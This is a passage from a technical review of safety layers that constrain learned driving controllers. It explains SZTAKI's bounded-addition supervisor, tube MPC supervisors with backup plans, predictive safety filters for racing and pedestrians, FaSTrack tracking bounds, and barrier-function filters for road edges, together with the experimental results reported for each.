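$$u_R=-(P_1 e+P_2\theta).$$

They show that the linearised car is stable for any positive gains $P_1$ and $P_2$. Suppose that the agent always pushes the steering to the left by the full bound. The car drifts left until the robust controller's correction cancels the push, which happens when $P_1e=\Delta_{\max}$. The car therefore settles at a distance of

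$$e=\frac{\Delta_{\max}}{P_1}$$

from the centreline. If $P_2^2\ge4lP_1$, the car approaches this distance without overshooting, and no other sequence of pushes within the bound can take it further. With a bound of 0.1 rad and a gain of 0.5 rad per metre, the car stays within 0.2 m.

That result is a true peak bound, but only for a straight track, a car that starts on the centreline, and steering that responds instantly and never reaches its limit. Each bend adds its own offset. The 2025 paper instead multiplies $\Delta_{\max}$ by the H-infinity norm. This gives the same number for the path error if the car doesn't overshoot, but it can be too low if the car does.

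In the 2024 paper, the limit on path error comes from simulation. Lelkó and Németh tried steering bounds between 0.01 and 0.5 rad on randomly generated tracks with measurement noise. With a bound of 0.01 rad the car weaved from side to side, and larger bounds gave faster and smoother driving. They settled on 0.164 rad, or 9.4 degrees, which gave a $\gamma$ of 0.99. The largest path error at this setting was 0.92 m, which they used as the supervisor's limit $e_{\max}$, although another track could produce a larger error.

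These values are generous for the small test car. An error of 0.92 m is about three times the distance between its axles, and 9.4 degrees is almost half its maximum steering angle of 20 degrees.

The supervisor enforces the 0.92 m limit only if it can find a suitable command. The paper does not prove that it always will, so recursive feasibility is not guaranteed. Predictive controllers with that property usually require each plan to end in a terminal set, a region where the car can remain safe from then on. Lelkó and Németh omit this set and argue that the robust controller takes over its role, but they do not compute the states from which that controller can keep the car on the track.

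The emergency response has the same weakness, because the supervisor does not check that the car will stop before the edge. Hard braking also uses up grip that the tyres need for steering, an effect the linear model omits. The proof therefore establishes stable steering and a bounded energy gain for the model, while the paper's evidence that the car stays on the track comes from tests. Staying on the track depends on four mechanisms working together: the speed limit, the bound on the steering addition, the error prediction and the emergency braking.

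### Comparison with predictive control

Lelkó and Németh compared their system with two racing controllers based on model predictive control, which uses a model of the car to plan a short distance ahead, applies the first command of the plan, and then plans again. One controller, learning model predictive control (LMPC), also improves its plans with data from earlier laps. After enough laps it reached a time of 6.8 s, which Lelkó and Németh describe as close to their own system's time. The agent without the supervisor drove more aggressively and finished sooner.

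The computing times show why the designers want a learned controller. The table gives the shortest and longest time each controller needed for one step. Model predictive contouring control (MPCC) is the other racing controller.

| Comparison | Agent alone | Agent with supervisor | Predictive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| With LMPC | 0.89–2.27 ms | 4.7–29.0 ms | 19.7–24.4 ms |
| With MPCC | 0.96–2.47 ms | 4.2–25.9 ms | 57.5–171 ms |

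The supervised agent has a clear advantage over MPCC. It is faster than LMPC on average, but its slowest step takes 29.0 ms, compared with 24.4 ms for LMPC. The slowest steps are presumably those in which the shortcut fails and the supervisor has to solve the full problem. The layer would then be slowest when the agent's command is dangerous, so a designer has to plan for the maximum step time rather than the average.

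Neither comparison provides much evidence about safety. For the LMPC test, Lelkó and Németh greatly reduced the noise and disturbances because LMPC could not handle them. In the MPCC test, the simulated car behaved exactly as the controllers' model predicted.

### The small-car test

The main physical test used an F1TENTH, a one-tenth-scale race car that many universities use for research. Lelkó and Németh laid out a track with cones on a 10 by 12 m area of polished concrete floor. The agent had not trained on this track. A laser scanner on the car detected the cones, and software calculated the centreline from them.

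The agent alone completed the first lap in 11.05 s but left the track on the second. With the safety layer, the car completed both laps, though the first took 29% longer, at 14.24 s.

Lelkó and Németh trace the failure to the last bend of the first lap. The agent took it too fast, so the car leaned and tilted the scanner. The measurements became inaccurate, the steering began to oscillate, and the car left the track at the next bend. The robust controller relies on the same scanner, so a faulty measurement could cause errors in both controllers. In this test, the layer avoided the problem by slowing the car before it leaned too far.

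With the layer on, the supervisor usually accepted the agent's steering, while the safe speed profile largely determined the speed. Lelkó and Németh do not count the interventions, but their description suggests that the speed limit did more than the steering bound to keep the car on the track. The robust controller might have done just as well without the agent, but the test did not include a run with the controller alone.

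One of the tests in the 2025 paper separates the two effects, because the car drove at a constant 1.5 m/s. The track existed only in software, and cameras in the room measured the car's position. On its own, the agent cut one bend so sharply that the car left the track almost every time. With the steering bound, the car stayed on the track, which is better evidence that the bound itself works.

The 2025 simulations also show how much lap time the agent saves. The robust controller alone followed the centreline and took 28.4 s per lap. The agent alone took 22.2 s and the combination 22.7 s, so the combination kept about 92% of the time saved. Speed was constant here too, so the saving came entirely from a shorter path.

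*Reinforcement Learning-Based Robust Vehicle Control for Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Tracking* (Lelkó, Németh and Gáspár, 2024) describes a simulation in which a car drove a scaled-down section of the Bahrain Formula 1 circuit with a path-error limit of 0.4 m. With the agent alone, the car exceeded the limit several times, and its largest error was almost 0.8 m. With the supervisor, it stayed within the limit.

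| Test | Agent alone | With the layer | Extra time | Path errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lelkó and colleagues, 2023, simulation | 59.95 s | 62.55 s | 4% | Agent alone broke the limit three times, layer never |
| Lelkó and Németh, 2024, small car | 11.05 s | 14.24 s | 29% | Agent alone left the track on lap two |
| Lelkó and colleagues, 2024, simulation | 32 s | 35 s | 9% | Almost 0.8 m alone, within 0.4 m with the layer |
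| Lelkó and Németh, 2025, simulation | 22.2 s | 22.7 s | 2% | Agent alone drove close to the edge |

The supervisor in the Bahrain simulation predicted only two steps ahead. If each step lasted 0.05 s, the length used for training in the 2025 paper, a car at its top speed of 4 m/s would cover 0.4 m in two steps. With braking of 5 m/s², it would need 1.6 m to stop. The check can therefore pass a command even when the car is already going too fast for the track ahead.

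The papers provide less physical evidence than their number suggests. Both the 2023 and the 2025 paper describe a small-car test in which the agent failed on the second lap and the layer made the lap 9.5% slower. The 2025 paper attributes the result to the supervisor's prediction of the path error, although the supervisor it describes only clips the steering. The two papers may therefore be reporting the same test. The cone-track tests also cover two laps each, too few to estimate how often the layer would fail.

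### A controller that adapts to speed, and a car that pulls out

The H-infinity design in the 2024 paper uses one fixed linear model, but a car responds differently to the same steering angle at 5 m/s and at 30 m/s. Linear parameter-varying (LPV) control removes this limitation by using a linear model whose coefficients depend on a quantity the car can measure, such as speed. The controller's gains change with the same quantity, and the proof then covers the whole range of speeds.

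Németh, Fazekas and colleagues (2023), in *LPV-based Control Design with Guarantees*, use an LPV controller for steering and let the supervisor scale its command as well as add to it:

$$u=\rho_L u_K+\Delta_L.$$

Here $u_K$ is the LPV controller's command and $\rho_L$ is a factor within fixed limits. If the factor can range from 0.8 to 1.2 and the addition can be up to 2 degrees in either direction, a command of 5 degrees lets the car steer anywhere from 2 to 8 degrees. The supervisor has more room to follow the learned system, but the designer must prove the bound for every permitted factor, which makes the LPV controller more cautious. The bound is again on energy, so it still limits average error rather than peak error.

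The learned part of this system is a network that imitates human steering. Németh and colleagues trained it on simulated drives along a 25 km route based on real streets in Budapest. They then simulated a situation absent from the training data, in which a parked vehicle suddenly moved into the car's path while the human driver held the steering wheel straight. The network turned the wheel, but not far enough to avoid a collision. The LPV controller commanded a larger angle, the supervisor increased the steering accordingly, and the car missed the obstacle.

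Among the group's published experiments, this comes closest to a test of the layer in a rare scenario, but it is a single simulated event. Németh and colleagues describe the obstacle as a change in the desired path, so the controllers already had a path around it. The layer corrected weak steering along that path, but it would not have helped if the path had led into the other vehicle, the planning fault described at the start.

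A longer simulated drive on the same route gives little evidence about peak errors. The car's path error ranged from −1.62 to 1.49 m with the layer, and errors were in the same range with the simulated driver alone. In the lane example, an error of 1.62 m would put the side of the car 0.82 m over the line.

### Training the agent inside the safety layer

If an agent trains without the safety layer, the layer's corrections later take the car to positions that the agent would not have reached by itself. The agent may steer badly there, as in the compounding errors of imitation learning. Training with the layer switched on avoids this. The supervisor limits each command the agent proposes, and the reward depends on what the car then does, so the agent learns to make good use of the range the supervisor allows.

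The design steps in the 2024 paper include such training, with the robust controller and the supervisor as parts of the simulated environment. But the paper also describes the agent's training and the controller's design as independent, so it is unclear how closely they were linked in the experiments. *A framework for improving LPV control performance level with reinforcement learning* (Németh, Lelkó and Gáspár, 2025) explicitly includes the layer in training for an LPV system. *Robust H∞ Control Synthesis with Learning in Additive Form for Autonomous Vehicles* addresses joint, iterative design for the H-infinity version.

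An agent trained with the layer in the loop may drive much worse when engineers switch the layer off. In the earlier example, outputs of 6 and 20 degrees both result in 3 degrees of steering, so the agent can't learn from the car's motion to prefer the milder one. If it does drive worse alone, a test that compares it with the complete system would exaggerate how much the layer helps. A fairer test would also include an agent trained without the layer.

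### Towards trajectory planners

Most of these systems limit steering and speed, but the group has also applied the idea to a learned planner for overtaking. Németh and Gáspár describe a planner, trained on scenarios with several vehicles, that outputs a route and a speed profile. They accept that it will produce unsuitable motion in some scenarios despite the large training set. In their simulated example, the car overtakes safely even when the learned output is unacceptable.

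Since 2025, other work from the institute has used learning in different parts of the control system. *Neural network-based controller combination for automated vehicles* (Fényes, Hegedűs and Gáspár, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to mix the outputs of four conventional controllers. *Linear Parameter Varying and Reinforcement Learning Approaches for Trajectory Tracking Controller* (Mihály, Vu and colleagues, 2025) combines LPV control and reinforcement learning to follow a given trajectory. *Learning-aided observer design for improving autonomous vehicle safety* (Mihály, Németh and colleagues, 2026) adds learning to the software that estimates the car's sideways motion during critical manoeuvres. A better estimate would help with failures such as the one on the cone track, where the car lost its position.

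None of these systems combines the bounded addition with a trajectory planner trained on rare scenarios. Lelkó and Németh name moving obstacles, such as pedestrians and other vehicles, as one of the most important remaining challenges, and expect that handling them will require reformulating the supervisor.

If such a planner were placed in front of the existing layer, the supervisor would need conditions on the road edges and on other vehicles, and a fallback trajectory that satisfies them. If the planner's trajectory replaced the centreline as the reference path, the H-infinity bound would limit how far the car could stray from that trajectory, even if the trajectory led off the road. If the centreline remained the reference, the layer would limit how far the planner could move the car away from it, even when the centreline was blocked.

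## Predictive control that certifies every step: the tube MPC supervisor

The supervisor in the SZTAKI systems can run out of acceptable commands because its short prediction does not ensure that the car will still have a safe way to continue. To prevent this, a supervisor based on model predictive control (MPC) searches for a complete manoeuvre before it lets a learned command through. The manoeuvre must be able to follow the command, stay within the constraints throughout and end in a state from which the car can remain safe.

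### Planning ahead with a model

At every step, an MPC controller solves an optimisation problem such as

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_i,u_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\;x_i\in X,\;\;u_i\in U,\;\;x_N\in X_N.$$

Here $x_0$ is the car's current state, $u_i$ is the command at step $i$, and $f$ is the model that predicts the next state. The cost $\ell$ typically penalises hard steering and distance from a reference path. $X$ contains the states that satisfy the constraints, such as keeping the whole car on the road, and $U$ contains the commands the actuators can carry out. The controller applies only $u_0$, measures the new state and solves the problem again. With a horizon of $N=30$ steps of 0.1 s, each plan covers three seconds.

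The last condition requires the plan to end in the terminal set $X_N$. From any state in this set, a simple known controller can keep the car in the set indefinitely, and therefore within its constraints. Without this condition, a plan could end with the car travelling at 20 m/s one metre from a wall, because the crash would happen just after the horizon.

MPC can drive the car itself, reshape a learned planner's whole trajectory, or test another controller's commands. When testing a command, the supervisor checks only whether the optimization problem has a solution. If it finds no plan that could follow the proposed command, it rejects the command.

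### The tube around the plan

The real car will not follow the model exactly. Tube MPC therefore splits the real state $x$ into a nominal state $\bar x$, which follows the model perfectly, and an error $e=x-\bar x$. The optimiser plans the nominal motion, and a feedback gain $K$ corrects the error:

$$u=\bar u+K(x-\bar x),\qquad e_{k+1}=(A+BK)\,e_k+d_k.$$

The second equation holds for a linear model $x_{k+1}=Ax_k+Bu_k+d_k$ with disturbance $d_k$. The nominal plan does not appear in the equation, so engineers can bound the error once, before the car drives, and use that bound for every plan.

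Suppose that $e$ is the sideways error in metres, that feedback shrinks it by a factor of 0.6 per step, and that each step adds at most 0.1 m. Starting from zero, the error is at most 0.1 m after one step, 0.16 m after two and 0.196 m after three. It never exceeds

$$0.1\,(1+0.6+0.6^2+\dots)=\frac{0.1}{1-0.6}=0.25\text{ m}.$$

The half-width of the tube is 0.25 m. The car in the lane example has 0.8 m of free road on each side, so the nominal plan must stay within 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55 m of the lane centre.

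The command limits need tightening too. In this example, feedback removes 40% of the error at each step, or up to 0.1 m. If the steering can move the car at most 0.3 m sideways per step, the plan may use only 0.2 m, so that 0.1 m remains for feedback.

### Testing a command and storing a backup

Nezami, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *A Safe Control Architecture Based on Robust Model Predictive Control*, use two tube MPCs, a Supervisor and a Controller. The Supervisor tests the commands of an operating controller, which can be a neural network, a tracking algorithm or a human driver. For a planner that outputs trajectories, the operating controller would be the planner together with its tracking controller. Nezami, Männel and colleagues (2022) presented an earlier version without a tube in *A Safe Control Architecture Based on a Model Predictive Control Supervisor*, and they named the mismatch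 between the model and the real system as a major challenge.

In each cycle, the layer predicts where the operating controller's command would take the car one step later. If the worst disturbance could make the car violate a constraint from there, the layer rejects the command. Otherwise, the Supervisor MPC looks for a safe plan that starts from the predicted state. If it finds one, the car executes the operating controller's command, and the Supervisor stores the first state and the first command of its own plan.

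If it finds none, the car executes the backup stored one cycle earlier:

$$u_k=\bar u^*_{0|k-1}+K\,(x_k-\bar x^*_{0|k-1}).$$

The asterisks mark the stored plan, and $k-1$ is the cycle in which the Supervisor computed it. From the next cycle on, the Controller MPC drives the car.

The Supervisor needs a wider tube than an ordinary tube MPC because it plans from a predicted state, which already contains one step of unknown disturbance. Nezami and colleagues require the tube $Z$ to satisfy

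$$A_KZ\oplus D\oplus A_KD\subseteq Z,\qquad A_K=A+BK,$$

where $D$ is the set of possible disturbances and $\oplus$ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. In the scalar example, this becomes $0.6z+0.1+0.06\le z$, so the half-width $z$ is 0.4 m instead of 0.25 m. The Supervisor's plan then has only 0.4 m of room on each side of the lane centre, compared with 0.55 m for a tube MPC that drives the car itself.

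### A terminal set along the road edge

The vehicle model assumes a constant forward speed, so the layer can steer but cannot brake. Because it can't bring the car to a standstill, its plans end in a 0.5 m wide strip along one edge of the road, where the car can drive past an obstacle. The layer chooses the left or right strip based on the obstacle's size and position.

The terminal set must lie within this strip, and the car must be able to stay in it under every permitted disturbance. Bends complicate this because the steering needed to stay near the edge changes with the road. Nezami and colleagues treat the turning of the road as an additional disturbance with known limits, so one terminal set works for every bend within those limits. The tube does not need this allowance because the nominal plan already accounts for the known curvature ahead.

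The drawback is that larger disturbances and sharper bends require a wider strip. In the scalar example, an error of 0.25 m in either direction already takes up 0.5 m, which leaves no room for the effect of bends.

### Why a safe answer now means a safe answer later

Suppose that at step $k-1$ the Supervisor found a plan with states $\bar x_0,\bar x_1,\dots,\bar x_N$ for steps $k$ to $k+N$. At step $k$ it finds no plan that could follow the operating controller's new command, so the car executes the backup.

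The proof first shows that the backup brings the car into the tube around $\bar x_1$. At step $k$, the car's state differs from $\bar x_0$ by $e+d_{k-1}$, where $e$ is an error within the tube and $d_{k-1}$ is the last disturbance. One step later, the error is $A_Ke+A_Kd_{k-1}+d_k$, which lies within $Z$ by the condition above. Since $\bar x_1$ satisfies the tightened constraints, the real car satisfies the original ones.

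The Controller MPC must then find a plan at step $k+1$. The rest of the stored plan, $\bar x_1,\dots,\bar x_N$, already meets all the Controller's conditions. This remainder is one step shorter than the original plan, so Nezami and colleagues give the Controller a horizon one step shorter than the Supervisor's. The Controller may find a better plan, but this one is always available.

In each later cycle, the Controller can drop the first step of its plan and add one at the end. The terminal set guarantees that a permitted command exists for the new step, so the problem still has a solution. This property is called recursive feasibility.

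The argument holds only if the strip at the road edge stays free beyond the horizon. If a barrier across a closed ramp comes into range, it blocks the terminal set, and the layer has no safe plan because the model does not include braking.

### 120 obstacle scenarios

Nezami and colleagues tested the design in 120 simulated scenarios in which it had to stop an operating controller from hitting an obstacle. The operating controller was pure pursuit, a simple path-following rule that steers towards a point ahead, rather than a learned system. In one scenario, it drove the vehicle along the road centre at 12 m/s towards an obstacle 50 m away. The Supervisor rejected its command 11.3 m before the obstacle, just under a second from impact, and the Controller MPC steered the vehicle around the obstacle.

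Speeds ranged from 5 to 20 m/s and obstacle widths from 0.1 to 2.5 m. The robust layer succeeded in every scenario, while the earlier version without a tube failed in about 37 scenarios (31%). A failure meant the Controller MPC had no solution after taking over, which does not always lead to a collision. In 13% of the scenarios, mostly those with the largest disturbances, the robust layer intervened one or two steps sooner than the version without a tube.

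The simulated car followed the layer's own linear model, with random disturbances inside the assumed bound. The theorem rules out failure under those conditions, so the perfect score confirms that the software works, but the simulation did not test the assumptions. The road was also 16 m wide. On a 7 m wide street with a 2.5 m wide obstacle in the middle, a 1.8 m wide car would have 0.45 m of sideways freedom on either side of the obstacle, which is less than the width of the terminal strip.

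### A filter for racing

Nezami's layer takes control away from the operating controller altogether. A predictive safety filter instead looks for the safe command closest to the proposed one, and leaves the learned system in charge whenever its commands are safe. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, replaced the usual MPC cost with

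$$\|u_d-u_0\|_W^2+\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\|\Delta u_i\|_{R}^2.$$

Here $u_d$ is the proposed command and $u_0$ is the first command of the filter's plan. The second term has a much smaller weight than the first and discourages abrupt changes $\Delta u_i$ between commands.

The test vehicle was a 1:28-scale car on a track 0.80 m wide. The filter ran 80 times per second and planned 60 steps ahead, or 0.75 s. Its vehicle model included how tyre grip levels off, which the linear models leave out.

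The terminal set contains states near steady driving along the centreline. Tearle and colleagues computed it for 21 road curvatures, the tightest with a radius of 0.4 m. They then ran 1,000 searches from random starting points for states from which the car would leave the set, and found none. This is good evidence but not a proof, because such searches can miss a state.

The design also leaves gaps in the guarantee. The terminal set applies only to sections of constant curvature, so it doesn't cover the points where a straight meets a bend, though Tearle and colleagues found that the car handled these changes in practice. They also made the track limits and the terminal condition soft constraints, which the solver can violate for a penalty. As a result, the solver always returns a command, even when no safe one exists. The filter also has no tube, so nothing in the design accounts for errors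 in the vehicle model.

In the first experiment, a person drove by joystick and deliberately missed corners or swerved towards the wall. The filter kept the car on the track for the recorded lap. In the second, a neural network learned to race by imitating a predictive racing controller, using DAgger. The network cut corners in its first training round, and the filter intervened repeatedly. By the fifth round, the filter made almost no major corrections. *Chronos and CRS* (2022) later included the same kind of filter in a software platform for miniature cars.

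### A full-size car and pedestrians it cannot see

*Experimental Validation of Safe MPC for Autonomous Driving in Uncertain Environments* (Batkovic, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) tested a safe MPC in a Volvo XC90 on a closed track. This MPC drives the car itself by following a reference trajectory, rather than checking another controller. Each plan covers five seconds (100 steps of 0.05 s) and ends in a standstill. Five seconds is enough because stopping from the top speed of 15.3 m/s at 5 m/s² takes about three.

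Other people's movements make recursive feasibility harder to prove, because a plan that was safe a moment ago may become unsafe when a pedestrian changes direction. Batkovic and colleagues solve this by predicting every position a pedestrian could reach. If $W_{n|k}$ is the region predicted at step $k$ for a later step $n$, they require

$$W_{n|k+1}\subseteq W_{n|k}.$$

New information can only shrink the region, so an old plan that avoided the region remains safe. Fail-safe trajectory planning applies a similar idea to other vehicles.

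A pedestrian who appears from behind a building breaks this condition unless the car has allowed for one. In a simulation without that allowance, the car saw the pedestrian after about 1.5 s, braked fully and still hit them. The researchers then placed a virtual pedestrian behind every corner that blocked the view. The car slowed as it approached, saw the real pedestrian in time and yielded.

On the track, the Volvo turned left at a four-way intersection with two crosswalks. It stopped for one pedestrian and crossed ahead of another. A laptop solved up to three versions of the problem in parallel, each with a different choice of whom to yield to. All finished within 40 ms, which fit the 50 ms cycle.

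The car had no working camera software, so the pedestrians on the track were simulated and the test provides little evidence about perception. The prediction model assumes that people use pavements and crosswalks and move within set speed limits, and the proof assumes that they avoid a stopped car. Unlike the tube supervisor, this MPC does not allow for disturbances to the car's own motion. The proof also requires a reference trajectory that the car can physically drive, which a learned planner may not supply.

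### Several plans at once

Learned planners often output several candidate trajectories with a probability for each. If the likeliest one leads to a blocked exit, a filter that stays close to it will stop the car safely but leave it stuck. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, let the filter consider all candidates together. They describe them as a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions over trajectories and minimise

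$$-\log\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_m\,\mathcal N(x_{0:N};\mu_m,\Sigma_m)$$

subject to the vehicle model and the constraints. Candidate $m$ has weight $\alpha_m$, mean trajectory $\mu_m$ and spread $\Sigma_m$. The filter therefore looks for a safe trajectory that the learned policy considers likely, and it can switch to another candidate when the favourite is blocked.

Jun and Joa tested the filter in 100 simulated parking scenarios with four possible goals. In half of them, a wall blocked the candidates that the policy initially favoured. The table gives the number of runs out of 50 in which the car reached any goal. One comparison method filters only the most likely candidate. The other filters each candidate separately and picks the result with the highest predicted reward.

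| Filter | Blocked, 1 s ahead | Blocked, 2 s ahead | Open, 1 s ahead | Open, 2 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest candidate only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Each candidate separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| All candidates together | 48 | 50 | 50 | 49 |

No filter caused a collision, so the filters differed in progress rather than safety. With four candidates, the combined filter took about 80 ms per step, compared with 237 to 351 ms for filtering each candidate separately.

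Jun and Joa acknowledge that their method does not guarantee recursive feasibility, because it has no terminal set. This matters less in the simulation than it would on the road. The obstacles stand still, and the modelled car can stop from 3 m/s within one 0.1 s step, so it can almost always stop in time. A real car braking at 5 m/s² would need 0.9 m to stop from that speed.

A short prediction was not enough to always keep the learned path-following system in *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) inside its permitted corridor. The system's filter simulates the motion briefly and picks the nearest acceptable steering command. When the car started up to 4.2 m from its path, the filter intervened often but did not prevent every departure. Recovery may have been impossible from some of those starts, which a terminal condition would have shown at the outset.

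### Computing the tracking error in advance

The tubes above rely on a linear model with a fixed feedback gain. Herbert, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FaSTrack*, compute a tracking-error bound for nonlinear vehicles by treating tracking as a chase. A simplified vehicle represents the planner and tries to get away, while a detailed model of the real vehicle pursues it. Disturbances help the planner. The largest separation under best play is

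$$V(r)=\sup_{\text{planner},\,d}\;\inf_{\text{tracker}}\;\max_{t\ge 0}\,\ell\big(r(t)\big),$$

where $r$ is the position and motion of the real vehicle relative to the planner's, and $\ell$ is the squared distance between them. The smallest value of $V$ gives the tightest bound that the tracker can hold forever. Real planners don't try to shake off their own vehicle, but this assumption makes the bound valid for every trajectory that the simplified vehicle could drive.

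The longer version, *FaSTrack* (2021), works through an example in which a car model with five state variables follows a model with three. The smallest $V$ is 0.004, and the bound is its square root, about 0.065 in the model's length units. In the simulation, the error stayed below 0.05. The computation took about 23 hours and 2 GB of memory, and five variables are close to the limit of the method. During driving, the car only looks up the stored solution, which takes about 2 ms.

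The planner must then keep at least this distance from every obstacle. FaSTrack corrects bad tracking but does not check the plan, so a learned planner that does not keep this distance can still cause a crash. The bound also fails if the planner draws a path that the simplified vehicle could not drive, such as one with a sudden jump.

Designing for the worst-case planner makes the bound large. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Fridovich-Keil and Tomlin) reduces this problem by switching from a fast planner with a wide bound to a slow one with a narrow bound near obstacles. In a test of the switching, a small quadrotor stayed within the bounds throughout.

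### Caution, computing time and the choice of bound

A tube has to cover a long run of worst-case disturbances in the same direction, which may rarely occur. If the disturbance in the scalar example were random and evenly spread between −0.1 and 0.1 m, the error would have a standard deviation of about 0.07 m. A tube of 0.15 m would contain the car roughly 95% of the time, and the plan could use 0.65 m instead of 0.55 m. But a steady crosswind pushes the same way at every step, so the smaller tube would not cover it.

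In experiments, tube MPC has performed both better and worse than ordinary MPC. *Tube-Based Robust Control Strategy for Vision-Guided Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reviews earlier trials in which a vehicle under random noise followed much more consistent paths with tube MPC than with ordinary MPC. It also describes a very cautious tube controller that performed worse than ordinary MPC. *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty* (2024) allows a small probability of violating a constraint and reduces caution further with contingency planning, which prepares a separate plan for bad outcomes.

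Computing time limits how detailed the model can be. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) warns that a solver may not find a feasible solution to a nonlinear problem in time. Controllers that test a limited number of sampled trajectories avoid this optimisation, but they can miss the only safe option.

If the solver finishes late, the layer can treat the result as a failed test and execute a stored backup, so a slow solver causes needless interventions rather than crashes. The supervisor of Nezami and colleagues stores only one command, so it would have to store the whole plan to handle several late results in a row.

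Another option is to do most of the computation during training. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a learned filter needed about 3 ms per step and kept a real car on an oval track while its driver tried to race. It slowed the car before bends instead of waiting until it was close to the edge. But proving that a learned filter is correct remains an open problem, so the faster computation comes without the guarantee.

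The disturbance bound is the hardest number to choose. A bound that is too small for an icy road lets unsafe plans through, but a larger one leaves less room on every road. If engineers allow for ice in the scalar example by assuming a disturbance of 0.2 m per step, the error can reach 0.5 m, and an ordinary tube MPC leaves only 0.3 m of room in any weather. The Supervisor's wider tube would grow to 0.8 m and take up the whole margin, so the Supervisor could approve only a plan exactly along the lane centre.

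*Safe Planning and Control under Uncertainty for Self-Driving* (Khaitan, Lin and Dolan, 2021) estimates the bound while the car drives, using Gaussian process regression, which predicts a quantity together with its uncertainty. The paper tests the resulting tube MPC in the CARLA driving simulator. Updating the bound can keep the tube narrow on a dry road and widen it on a slippery one. The estimate depends on measurements, though, so it may still be too small when the car first reaches the ice.

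## Keeping the car inside the road edges: a barrier-function filter

A barrier-function filter needs much less computation than tube MPC, which gets its guarantee by computing a whole manoeuvre in every cycle. The filter checks how close the car is to the road edge and how fast the gap is shrinking, and corrects the current command if the combination is dangerous.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is a number calculated from the car's state $x$ that is positive while the car is safe and zero at the limit. For a road edge, the obvious choice is the distance from the side of the car to the edge. The filter then requires

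$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The closer the car is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. If the condition always holds, $h(t)$ is at least $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, which shrinks but never reaches zero.

Suppose the car is 0.5 m from the edge and approaching it at 0.6 m/s, with $\alpha$ = 1 per second. Then $\dot h$ is −0.6 m/s, which is below the minimum of −0.5 m/s that the condition allows, so the filter steers the car back. At 0.1 m from the edge, the car could approach at no more than 0.1 m/s. With $\alpha$ = 2 per second, the car could approach at up to 1 m/s when 0.5 m from the edge, so the filter would not intervene. A larger $\alpha$ therefore means fewer but later corrections.

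To find the permitted command closest to the learned command $u_L$, the filter solves

$$\min_u\;(u-u_L)^\top R\,(u-u_L)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha h(x),\quad u_{\min}\le u\le u_{\max}.$$

The matrix $R$ sets how heavily the filter penalizes changes to the steering relative to changes to the acceleration. In common vehicle models $\dot h$ depends linearly on the command, so the optimization problem is a quadratic program, like the SZTAKI supervisor's. If the learned command already meets the conditions, the filter passes it on unchanged.

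### Why steering needs a second derivative

The program above has a gap when the command is a steering angle. Steering turns the car, the new heading changes its sideways speed, and only then does its distance from the edge change. For a car with speed $v$ that points towards the edge at an angle $\theta$,

$$\dot h=-v\sin\theta.$$

This formula does not include steering, so if the condition fails, no steering command can correct it at that instant. Steering appears only in the second derivative $\ddot h$, the sideways acceleration away from the edge, so $h$ is said to have relative degree two.

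A higher-order barrier function deals with this by applying the condition twice. Let $s=\dot h+\alpha h$ be the room left in the original condition. Requiring $\dot s\ge-\alpha s$ gives

$$\ddot h+2\alpha\dot h+\alpha^2h\ge0.$$

If the car is 0.5 m from the edge and closing at 0.4 m/s, the original condition holds with 0.1 m/s to spare. The new condition requires a sideways acceleration of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 m/s² away from the edge, so the filter starts to steer earlier. The proof covers only cars that begin with both $h$ and $s$ at zero or above, which excludes a car closing at 0.6 m/s at the same distance when the filter is switched on.

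### Road edges of any shape

Maps usually store road edges as polylines, which are chains of short straight segments. The ordinary distance to a polyline is awkward for a barrier function because the filter needs derivatives, and the distance's gradient can jump where two segments meet. Xu, Che and Alrifaee (2025), in *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, avoid this problem with a pseudo-distance from an older trajectory planner.

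The method gives each corner point of the polyline a tangent direction, for instance the direction from the previous corner to the next one. Along a segment from $p_1$ to $p_2$, both the position and the tangent change gradually:

$$p_\lambda=(1-\lambda)p_1+\lambda p_2,\qquad t_\lambda=(1-\lambda)t_1+\lambda t_2,\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

For a point $p$ on the car, the software finds the $\lambda$ at which the line from $p_\lambda$ to $p$ is perpendicular to $t_\lambda$. The length of this line is the pseudo-distance to the segment, and the smallest pseudo-distance over all segments is the distance to the edge. Because neighbouring segments share a tangent at their common corner, the line's direction no longer jumps there.

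The filter covers the car with a row of equal circles and subtracts their radius from the distance between each centre and the edge. Three circles and two edges give six conditions. For $n$ circles on a car of length $\ell$ and width $w$, the radius is

$$r=\sqrt{\left(\frac{\ell}{2n}\right)^2+\left(\frac{w}{2}\right)^2}.$$

Xu and colleagues stress that their filter follows the true shape of the road, but it does enlarge the car by covering it with circles. For a car 5 m long and 1.9 m wide, three circles have a radius of 1.26 m and stick out 0.31 m on each side, which uses up more than a third of the 0.8 m in the lane example. Five circles would reduce the overhang to 0.12 m but take longer to check.

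Instead of the higher-order condition above, the filter limits the approximate change in $h$ over one time step $\Delta t$:

$$\Delta t\,\dot h+\tfrac12\Delta t^2\,\ddot h\ge-\alpha_1h.$$

With $\Delta t$ = 0.05 s and $\alpha_1$ = 0.1, the car may lose up to a tenth of its remaining margin per step, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 2 per second. The full version adds a small term for the error in this approximation, but the experiments set it to zero.

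### 364 collisions without the filter, none with it

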